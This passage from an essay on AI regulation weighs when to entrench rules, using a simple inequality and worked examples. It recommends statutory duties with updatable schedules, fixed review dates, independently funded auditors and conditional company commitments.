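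A rough calculation shows where each argument applies. Let *e* be the chance that a rule is mistaken or soon will be, and *r* the chance that pressure would remove a sound one. Suppose that losing a sound rule costs as much as being stuck with a mistaken one, and that lawmakers would correct an ordinary rule promptly. Entrenchment is then worthwhile if *r*(1 − *e*) is greater than *e*, or

*r* > *e* / (1 − *e*)

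If a duty to report serious accidents has a 10% chance of being a mistake, entrenching it makes sense once the chance of losing it exceeds 11%. If a compute threshold has a 60% chance of going out of date, entrenching it never makes sense, because the chance of losing it would have to exceed 150%. The calculation changes if a mistake could kill many people, because losing a sound rule would then do far more harm than keeping a bad one. Supporters of a hard cap on training in effect make this argument.

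Pressure may also matter less than it seems. The state policies in Freitas-Groff's study lasted mostly because people lost interest in them, but AI companies are unlikely to lose interest in the rules that govern them.

### Four choices the evidence supports

Lawmakers should put duties in a statute and numbers in a schedule that a regulator can update. The EU has roughly this arrangement, and it is what the river compact most lacked. Its main weakness is that a regulator under pressure can loosen a threshold as easily as tighten it. Requiring extra approval only for loosening would help, but thresholds that are too strict would then take longer to correct.

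Reviews should have fixed dates, and a rule should stay in force if its review produces no agreement. That avoids giving ministers the kind of leverage they have over the BBC. The drawback is that whoever benefits from the existing rule can refuse to agree to changes until the review ends, as some of the Colorado River states have done.

Auditors and trustees should have money and information that the company doesn't control. One way is to pay auditors from a levy on all developers and let a public body assign them. Governments voted to close the Bank for International Settlements, and it survived partly because it had its own income. But having its own income doesn't ensure that others will accept an overseer's decisions. OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire its chief executive in 2023, but it had to take him back within a week because staff and investors sided with him.

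Companies that want to promise restraint should publish in advance what limits they will accept if their rivals accept them too, and who will judge whether the rivals have. A company gives up little under a conditional promise until others join, so it has less reason to abandon the promise, and a government could turn the promise into law. But if each company promises to act only after the others have, none will have to act.
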